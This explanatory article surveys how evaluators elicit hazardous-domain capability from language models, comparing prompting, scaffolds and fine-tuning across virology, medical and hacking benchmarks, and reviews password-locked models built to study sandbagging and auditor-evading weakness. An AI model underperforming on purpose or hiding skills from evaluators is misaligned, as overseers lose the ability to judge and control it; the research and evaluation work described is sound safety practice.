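# Fine-tuning versus prompting for eliciting hazardous-domain capability from language models

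## What is compared, and what a higher score can mean

Developers of large language models, and a number of government institutes, test the models for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the test failed to bring it out. To guard against such a failure, evaluators use prompting, which changes only the text the model is given, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further and so changes the model itself. A fine-tuned model may well score higher than a prompted one, but the higher score is harder to interpret because training can also add abilities the model didn't have.

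### What training and prompting change

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. During pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the network predicts the next piece of a document from the pieces before it, and each error leads to a small correction of the weights. The model learns most of what it can later say about virology or chemistry at this stage. Developers who worry about the model learning hazardous material can use data filtering, which leaves hazardous documents out of the training data.

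Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network, using a small fraction of the original compute. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions and the answers the model should learn to reproduce, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The usual measure of error is −log₂ p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer y given the question x. If training raises that probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the error falls from 3 bits to 1 bit.

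Reinforcement learning (RL) works without supplied answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to the guide, this training cannot improve a model whose success rate on a task is 0%, because there is never a good answer to reward. RL therefore works mainly on tasks the model already sometimes gets right, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would never have produced. This distinction is not absolute, because a long RL run can build one small success on another, and a model that browses the web during training may pick up new facts.

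Prompting does not change the model's weights. Every word in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the words that follow, so instructions, worked examples or a pasted document can change the answer substantially, but the effect ends with the conversation. Evaluators often add a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

A prompt can direct a model to use a capability it has learned or can supply that capability itself, and only success with the first kind of prompt is much evidence about what the weights contain. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable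 prompt does not itself provide the capability, so it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. They concede that the definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which matter just as much to anyone who can fine-tune the model.

A latent capability is a skill or fact that the weights already support but that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Elicitation is any method of bringing it out, by prompting or by training. Teaching is training that adds a skill or fact the weights did not hold. It is very hard to show that a capability is absent, because an undiscovered prompt might still bring it out.

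Elicitation and teaching can look the same from outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training, and that the score can rise afterwards in both cases. For risk the difference matters a lot. Someone with a few examples and little computing power may manage to bring out a latent skill, while a missing one forces them to find the information first. (Donoway and colleagues, like *Bits That Count*, propose to tell the cases apart by measuring how much information the training puts in.)

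### Who can train the model

Most people use the strongest models through a website or a programming interface. They can write prompts and build scaffolds, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning as a service while keeping control of the process. OpenAI, for instance, screens every uploaded training set before a job can run. It is also phasing the service out. Under its published schedule, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining self-serve customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Ordinary OpenAI customers will then be mostly limited to prompting.

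Anyone who holds the weights can do much more. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run on private machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to Bengio and colleagues, a malicious holder can fine-tune the model for harmful uses, delete the code that blocks them, or undo the earlier safety training. Fine-tuning doesn't always require much data; some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Theft would expose a closed model to the same risks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

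This is why evaluators want to know the score after tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that a rigorous risk assessment has to test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including fine-tuning. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models' capabilities, makes the same argument for models that someone might steal or that a laboratory's own employees might alter.

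METR's guidelines also give two reasons for active elicitation that apply when the weights are safe. First, if a company deploys a model widely, many users will try many prompts, and evaluators can't easily put an upper limit on what those users will find. Second, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

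A score obtained by fine-tuning still reflects only the elicitation methods available at the time of the test. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have elicited latent capabilities from models long after release. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a well-staffed test team can stand in for lone attackers but probably not for everything the whole research community will later invent. A developer can retest a hosted model as methods improve and act on the result, but after publishing the weights it can only learn that its estimate was too low.

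### What the tests measure

Evaluators cannot test whether a model can help make a pathogen by letting it do so. Redwood Research describes the usual alternative, which is to choose a measure of the harm, build a proxy task that resembles the harmful work or contains easier parts of it, measure the model on the proxy, and extrapolate. Four such proxy benchmarks appear repeatedly.

- WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score shows that a model can pick the right fact from a short list, which is a long way from turning facts into a workable plan.
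- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on experiments that have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote them and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the text-only part, cautions that the test measures risk-relevant virology knowledge and not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.
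- ProtocolQA asks a model to find errors in written laboratory protocols. In the short-answer version that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. A model could beat that and still be a poor guide for a beginner at the bench.
- Capture-the-flag challenges come from security competitions. Each hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. They are much smaller than a real company's network, and usually nobody is defending them.

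Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result on their cybersecurity tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills an autonomous attack would need, but they don't treat a good result as proof that the model is dangerous. That seems right, though a poor result is reassuring only if the evaluators elicited the skills the model had.

If the fine-tuning questions resemble the test questions, the model may improve on the proxy test but hardly improve at the hazardous work the test is meant to represent. METR therefore has evaluators improve the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another. A much higher score on the first set suggests that the model has been tuned too closely to those tasks.

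### The five parts of a gain

When a score rises after fine-tuning, up to five things may have changed.

A higher score may mean that the model refuses less. Safety training makes released models decline many hazardous questions, and a refusal usually scores nothing. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, the released model scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. If such a model scores higher because it starts answering, the gain does not come from learning any biology.

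A fine-tuned model may also have learned the expected answer format. A model that writes a paragraph where the grader expects a single letter loses points on questions it could have answered correctly. Donoway and colleagues distinguish learning the format, which takes few examples and happens early in training, from gaining the capability, which takes more data. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

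Better tool use is the source of a higher score most easily mistaken for greater knowledge. Many tests provide a browser or a command line, and a model can fail because it misuses the tool or gives up with most of its budget unused. Training can correct both problems. But a model that searches better will also return facts that are not stored in its weights, so the evaluator has to run the test without the browser before concluding that the model itself knows more biology.

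The remaining explanation for a higher score is that fine-tuning recovered knowledge or added it. Recovered knowledge was already in the weights, but ordinary prompts did not elicit it. Sometimes this is because the developer applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The return of that knowledge after further training is called relearning. New knowledge comes from the fine-tuning data.

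METR similarly classes refusals, simple formatting errors and many mistakes with tools as "spurious" failures, because a little training data or better software fixes them on almost any task. It classes a lack of domain knowledge as a "real" failure with no obvious fix. METR presents these categories as informed guesses from its experience of evaluating models and had not confirmed them by experiment. An evaluator can count refusals and badly formatted answers by reading the transcripts, but can't separate recovered knowledge from new knowledge that way, since the correct answer looks the same in both cases. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this problem about earlier studies in which fine-tuning reversed safety training, because it was not clear whether the tuning had brought out hidden capabilities or trained them back in. Records of the pretraining data help somewhat. If filtering successfully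 kept a body of facts out of that data, a model that states those facts after tuning must have learned them from the tuning.

The parts also depend on one another. A model that still refuses can gain a lot of knowledge and show none of it, so the size of each part depends on what the evaluator removes first.

### The baseline and the gap recovered

To measure what domain fine-tuning adds, evaluators first have to remove the effect of refusals. The fair baseline is a helpful-only model, which has been trained not to refuse, with good prompts and the same tools as the domain-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues report that they could use this kind of training to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while scores held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because the helpful-only model is itself fine-tuned, the comparison is between training that only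 stops refusals and training aimed at the hazardous subject.

Evaluators can then express the gain as a share of the distance to some reference score, as *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does with its results:

gap recovered = (tuned − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

In an invented example, the released model scores 10 on a test because it refuses most of the questions. The helpful-only version, with good prompts, scores 30. After fine-tuning on the domain it scores 42, and the reference, say a panel of human experts, scores 60. Of the 32-point rise from the released model to the tuned one, 20 points come from removing refusals and 12 from domain training. Domain training has therefore recovered (42 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 12/30, or 40%, of the gap between the helpful-only version and the reference. Using the released model as the baseline would give 32/50,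 or 64%, and wrongly credit domain training with gains from the much simpler step of removing refusals. The released model's score is still useful when anyone can download the weights, because the rise from 10 to 42 shows how much an evaluation of the public version alone would miss.

The percentage depends heavily on the reference. If a stronger model that scores 90 replaces the experts, the same 12 points recover 20% of the gap. If the reference is only slightly above the baseline, even a small gain produces a large percentage. The word "recovered" makes sense when the reference is the same model's score before unlearning, but it can mislead when the reference is a human expert, because 40% then measures how much of the gap the model has closed, not whether any of those 12 points were in the weights beforehand.

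Small test sets also make scores noisy. The text-only part of the VCT has 107 questions, so the difference between scores of 30% and 42% has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent. That 12-point gain is a little under two standard errors. Comparing the two models question by question would usually reduce the standard error, but many reported gains are smaller than 12 points.

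The baseline may also be too low for reasons that helpful-only training does not fix. Redwood Research argues that such training should remove behavior that appears across many tasks, such as a general aversion to harmful requests. It may not remove behavior confined to a few tasks, such as deliberate underperformance on only the most sensitive ones. Capability-specific fine-tuning might correct that, and the resulting gain would be elicitation even though the prompted helpful-only model had shown no sign of the skill.

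Careless prompting is a more ordinary cause of a low baseline. Suppose the evaluators in the invented example had given the helpful-only model bare questions and recorded 24, where good prompts would have given 30. Domain training would then seem to add 18 points and recover half of the gap, but good prompts alone would have produced a third of that gain.

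## What prompting, worked examples and tools recover without training

Poor prompts and scaffolds can make a model look much less capable than it is. Without any change to its weights, one model solved 26 of 85 hacking challenges with a crude scaffold and one attempt, and 79 with a better scaffold and five attempts.

### What each method supplies

An instruction states the task, the form the answer should take and perhaps the role the model should write in. This small amount of information can change a score a lot, because a pretrained model can write like a careless forum poster as well as like an expert. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which the prompt alone changed accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by more than 10%. If the model never learned a fact, an instruction cannot help with it unless the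 instruction includes that fact.

The evaluator can put several worked examples before the real question, and the model picks up the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples show the format, the level of detail and the kind of reasoning that leads to a right answer. They may also supply facts the model lacks. Examples take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The evaluator also needs good examples, which are easy to find for medical exams and much harder to find for work that few people have done and fewer have written up.

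Step-by-step reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces. If the first word has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in that one step. A model that writes out intermediate results can read them back and build on them. Many recent models do this without being asked because their developers trained them to, so evaluators of these models start with a gain they once got by prompting. Reasoning can't recover a fact that the weights don't hold, and an early mistake often carries through to the answer.

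An evaluator can also let the model try several times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is about 65%. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something reveals which one worked. Submitting the flag in a hacking challenge shows whether it is right, but the only sure check on a laboratory protocol is to run the experiment. Without a check, the evaluator has to use the model's most common answer.

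To use tools, a model needs a scaffold, a program that runs its commands and returns the results in a loop. In ReAct, a common design, the model writes a thought and then a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the prompt, and the model reads the output before its next thought. The model can then calculate exactly, use other people's software and get feedback on its mistakes. Long tasks remain hard. A scaffold can make the model stop and plan, but it can't ensure that the plan is good. If a task needs 30 steps in a row and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes only about 21% of the time unless it can notice and repair its errors. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks called InterCode-CTF, explains that such tasks require several programming languages, a multi-step plan for each sub-problem and a change of strategy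 when a plan fails.

Prompts that overcome refusals can also make a model's answers worse, so an evaluator who relies on them may underestimate the model's ability.

### Prompting against domain training in medicine

The comparison between good prompting and domain training is best studied in medicine, because medical exams are public and many groups have released medically trained models. The main studies date from 2023 to 2025 and tested models that are now several generations old.

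Nori and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, from 81.4% with five worked examples to 90.2% by changing only the prompt. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of the general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. The result challenged the assumption, held by many researchers in 2023, that a general model needed specialist training to excel at medicine.

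The Medprompt method starts with a training set of questions that have official answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and the program keeps the reasoning only where the answer matches the official one. For each test question, the program finds the five stored questions closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. The shuffling counters GPT-4's tendency to choose answers in certain positions in the list.

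Step-by-step reasoning added the most, 3.4 percentage points, while worked examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. These figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

Medprompt uses no medical expertise apart from the official answers. Compared with asking the question alone, it raised GPT-4's score by an average of 7.1 points in medicine and 7.3 points in other subjects, including accounting, law and philosophy. The similar gains suggest that the prompts mostly helped GPT-4 use what it already knew. To avoid tuning the prompt to the test, the researchers hid 20% of each question set until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others. The researchers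 could not rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's pretraining data, though an earlier check had found no sign of this.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 doesn't cleanly separate prompting from fine-tuning. The two systems started from different base models, so the 3.7-point difference on MedQA may simply reflect a stronger GPT-4. Med-PaLM 2 also used elaborate prompts, with as many as 44 calls to the model for one question. Medprompt's lead was not consistent across tests. The two systems tied at 95.2% on a test of professional medicine, and Medprompt led by only 0.2 points on questions about research abstracts. Medprompt also needs the same kind of answered questions that fine-tuning would use. If GPT-4 never answered a type of question correctly, the filter would leave no examples of it, much as reinforcement learning makes no progress from a success rate of zero.

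Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, controlled for differences in base model by comparing ten language models that other groups had trained further on medical material with the general models they came from. For each model, they searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the best. They counted one model as better only when the difference was statistically significant.

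On questions of medical knowledge, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.4% of comparisons, tied in 49.4% and lost in 38.2%. The researchers left out models that had already trained on the questions. Some of the losses probably came from answer format rather than lost knowledge. With no worked examples, the medical models lost 34.8% of comparisons when they wrote freely, but only 14.6% when the researchers restricted them to the answer letters.

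The choice of prompt could change whether a medical model appeared better than its base model. Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its three-example comparisons when each model had its own best prompt. When the researchers gave both models the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5%. On one of the test sets, the two models' best formats differed mainly in how they marked the headings "Question" and "Answer". Across all the medical models, the win rate without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the researchers chose the prompt for the medical model alone and ignored statistical noise. An evaluator who puts far more effort into fine-tuning for a hazardous subject than into the baseline prompt risks overstating the benefit of fine-tuning in the same way.

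*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the team's shorter first version, covered only prompting. For the extended version, the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none, though their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points. On questions about real clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. Training on medical text had apparently given the models a small advantage that prompting did not bring out.

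Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have been trained on relevant medical text, perhaps even the same text used later to adapt them. That would explain why further training added so little. It also limits how far the medical result applies to hazardous subjects, because if a developer had filtered hazardous documents out of the pretraining data, further training would be the model's first exposure to them.

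### How better scaffolds overturned a low hacking score

InterCode-CTF's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the benchmark's 100 tasks. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81, or 29%. Later that year, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, using only prompting, ordinary tools and repeated attempts.

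The jump from 29% to 95% overstates the gain from better elicitation, because the earlier studies used other models and slightly different task sets. The team's own runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o provide a fairer comparison.

| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, redesigned scaffold | 5 | 79 |
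| GPT-4o, redesigned scaffold, with the stronger o1-preview model making the plan | 5 | 81 |

The original scaffold allowed the model ten actions and showed it only the last five, with each output cut to 500 characters. The redesigned scaffold gave the model 30 turns, its full history, more hacking software, a ReAct loop and a planning step.

Repeated attempts can be misleading, as the second row of the table shows. If GPT-4o had had a 30% chance on every task, it would have solved about 97% of them in ten independent attempts, but it solved 50%. Its chance on many of the other 42 tasks must have been close to zero, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that those tasks were beyond the model. With the redesigned scaffold and half as many attempts, it solved at least 36 of those 42.

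No single change explains the improvement. The team took the agent that had solved 81 tasks and altered one part at a time. It solved 8 fewer tasks without the feature that makes the model write its commands in a valid format, and 4 fewer when limited to 10 turns instead of 30. Removing the plan lost 3 tasks, as did removing the extra software. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost 10, so the model mattered more than any one part of the scaffold. A more elaborate design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than ReAct with a plan.

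Some of the score may come from memorised flags. An earlier agent built on GPT-3.5 had occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, and Turtayev and colleagues suspect that part of the benchmark was in the training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that those tasks were probably easy. Memorisation can't easily explain the gain from 26 to 79, since both scores came from GPT-4o. The tasks are at high-school level, so a score near the ceiling doesn't show how well the agent would do on harder attacks.

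Scores also rose on a benchmark other than InterCode-CTF. Turtayev and colleagues cite Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team redesigned the agent for a benchmark published by Meta. The score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, a type of memory error, and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption.

Palisade later looked for scaffolds outside its own team. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions with tracks open to anyone's AI agents and $7,500 in bounties. AI teams finished in the top 5% of a competition with 400 teams and the top 10% of one with 8,000. The agents reliably solved challenges that take the median human participant an hour or less. The rankings don't show how much the scaffolds added, but a developer can use them as an outside check on a low score from its own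 tests.

### When a better scaffold adds little

METR found a much smaller effect in March 2024. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, mostly programming, system administration and question answering, with only two hacking tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools succeeded about 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and spent more computation on each task, which raised the rate to about 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. It also involved fine-tuning, because the strongest agent proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

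The two groups' results are compatible, because a new scaffold recovers a lot of capability when the old one was limiting the agent. METR's simplest agent already had a command line, Python and a budget of 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, and its success rate had levelled off by that point. The original InterCode agent, by contrast, often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

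METR may have overestimated how much OpenAI's training added, since it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Its estimate of how much scaffolds add may be too low for hazardous work, because it did not choose tasks for how dangerous they were, and it thought that skills further from those OpenAI had already trained might have more room for easy improvement.

### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

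None of these studies compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same material. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did so in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the documents but were not stated explicitly in them.

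The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was widest for reversals. Someone who reads that a fictional person directed a film can also name the director when given the film. With the whole data set in the prompt, Gemini answered nearly all such questions correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning it got almost none right, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

The difference was smaller elsewhere. On syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements into a third, fine-tuning did better than chance and the prompt did much better than fine-tuning. The researchers also built a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning got some reversals right on this test, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts, but the prompt did moderately better.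 When the documents contained only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, both methods struggled with what followed from it. In preliminary tests with an invented mathematical procedure, the prompt again did better, especially when there were few examples.

The researchers prompted a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the documents, then added this text to the training data without bringing in any outside facts. Fine-tuning on the larger set did much better and in many cases outperformed prompting. The model could already draw the inferences when the documents were in its prompt, and training on them made them available later without the documents.

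A poor result after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use the material, and an evaluator should at least try putting the same documents in the prompt. The experiments compare two ways of supplying facts the weights lack, so they are less informative about latent skills, and the main ones used a single model. For the largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one document in eight into the prompt, partly because the model became confused as the text grew.

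### What untuned models now score in virology

General models now beat specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test without the evaluator training them in virology. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, reported the 2025 figures in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions selected to match their own expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

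In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The model refused no questions and scored 52.0%, more than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a later model without Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives a higher range of 55% to 61% for the latest models, which could be due to differences in models, scaffolds or scoring.

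Comparisons between reports need some care because SecureBio counts 322 questions in the full test while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279, and the Beam report's expert score of 21.1% applies only to the text-only part. "Untuned" means only that SecureBio did no training of its own, so the scores include any gains from OpenAI's training. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's training contributed more than anything METR added afterwards. Even a model that scores 54% misses nearly half the test, which leaves room for domain training to raise the score.

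Refusals limit what these tests can measure. On SecureBio's companion test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher on those it answered. Those may have been the easier ones, so its score is a poor guide to how it would have done on the rest.

Ordinary users may get much less out of a model than an evaluator does. Hindustan Times describes a study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices took the virology test with the help of language models and scored 28%. The models that scored 55% to 61% may be newer than the ones the novices used, so the gap does not reliably measure how much capability the novices failed to elicit.

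A laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site found no significant benefit from access to language models. The trial asked 153 people with minimal experience in biology to carry out tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet. One of the researchers said that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months before the results appeared, and Active Site has planned a second trial.

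## Tests on models whose skills were deliberately hidden

A better scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 26 hacking tasks to 79, which proved that the first score was too low but left open whether the second was too. The same problem arises in every natural case, where nobody has deliberately hidden the model's skills. If an evaluator trains a model and its score doesn't rise, either the training failed or the model had no further skill to elicit, and nobody can tell which without knowing the model's best possible score. Confirmed natural elicitation failures are also rare. Greenblatt and colleagues cite one, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

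Researchers therefore build models with a hidden skill of known size. Fabien Roger of Redwood Research proposed the method in *Password-locked models* (2023). A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the password, and badly otherwise. Researchers can measure the model's score with and without the password, then test whether some method recovers the skill without using it. The score with the password is the reference for the gap recovered. "Recovered" can be taken more literally here than when the reference is a human expert, because the same model produces the reference score when given the password.

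Roger had two kinds of deliberate underperformance in mind. A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or a company might train its model to look weak to auditors. Evaluators of hazardous capabilities worry about both, but they also use the results as a guide to ordinary failures of elicitation, which requires a larger inference.

### How many demonstrations restored the skill

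Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For each training problem, the model learned to reproduce a strong answer when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answer when it did not. Many of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would not treat any odd sentence as the password.

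The researchers then fine-tuned each locked model on good answers to a separate set of problems, without the password, and tested it on problems they had held back. The four main tasks included MATH, a collection of mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Good answers came from | Score after fine-tuning |
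|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Close to the password score after a few examples |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Close to the password score after a few examples |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Most of the gain after a few examples, but well short of the password score |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Official answers | Close to the password score after a few hundred examples |

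On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model to program. The training must have changed which of two learned behaviours the model used, and this is about as clean a case of elicitation as anyone has produced. (The next section takes up how to measure the small amount of information such training puts in.)

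MMLU needed far more examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which conveys little about the behaviour the trainer wants and is easy to memorise. The fault-finding task probably fell short because the researchers had used RL to make the strong version of that model, and RL worked better on this task than fine-tuning on the reference explanations. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong version's answers instead, it came very close to the password score.

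### Whether unlocking one skill unlocks others

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of the area of concern. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by training on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and testing the model on the rest. They split MATH by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU by subject. They also locked one model on both coding and mathematics to see whether training on either would unlock the other.

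Demonstrations covering only part of the range of problems usually restored the skill as fully as demonstrations covering all of it, although results on MMLU varied by subject. This isn't very surprising on MATH, given how few examples were enough to restore the skill. More surprisingly, when a model was locked on two different tasks, or with a separate password for each subject, training on one task or subject also unlocked the others. The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general may be more salient to the model than answering correctly in biology specifically, even when the locking process is designed to separate them.

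This would be useful for hazardous subjects, because evaluators could train a model on harmless material and recover its hazardous skills too. Later work found a model on which this method failed.

### What happens when the demonstrations are poor

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good answers with answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password. Adding more of the same demonstrations did not close the gap. It is apparently hard to train a locked model to copy all of a weaker model's mistakes, so it does somewhat better than the weaker model, but it still learns to perform below its ability.

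In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The researchers conclude that if Claude 3 had skills the earlier model lacked, this training may have recovered only some of them, so a low score would be less reassuring than it looks.

### What RL can do with only a score

Evaluators who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, and can then use RL, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used a simple version in which a model attempts many problems, the researchers fine-tune it on its best attempts, and the cycle repeats. They also tried training on pairs of better and worse answers.

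Both approaches recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and fault-finding when the weak behaviour was good enough to produce an occasional correct answer. Results were worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at MATH that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. When the researchers made a locked model imitate random text, RL could not recover the skill at all. Two models with the same hidden skill can therefore perform very differently after RL, depending on how badly each performed before it.

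Roger had reported a similar failure in his original essay. He trained four small models to add up long lists of numbers correctly when given the password, and to leave out every number after the sixth when not. RL barely improved any of the models' sums without the password, though he thought more training and expertise might have worked. He also used RL to train the models to write favourable product reviews, and they quickly learned to use phrases like "excellent product". So did a model that he had trained only on reviews of three stars or fewer, without any password. The good score on that task was not evidence of a hidden skill, because RL could produce the behaviour from almost any starting point.

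Poor demonstrations can help when combined with RL. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached a high score in fewer steps when they first fine-tuned the locked model on a few answers of middling quality. The answers only need to be good enough for the model to start succeeding sometimes, even if they fall short of its hidden skill.

### Locks that resist prompting

Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, so these experiments weren't a fair test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind that was harder to unlock, which they made with a technique called circuit-breaking.

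*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that the training for a standard lock acts on the words the model produces. Circuit-breaking adds a stage that also makes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) differ when the password is absent.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining methods appeared to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

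Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. A multiple-choice question requires only one correct letter, so a prompt that briefly weakens the lock may be enough. A program can run to hundreds of tokens, and the lock can interfere with each one. Later work on steering gives this explanation some support. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that circuit-breaking acts again each time the network runs. A fixed change to the activations is undone further on, and the model never resumes writing coherent text.

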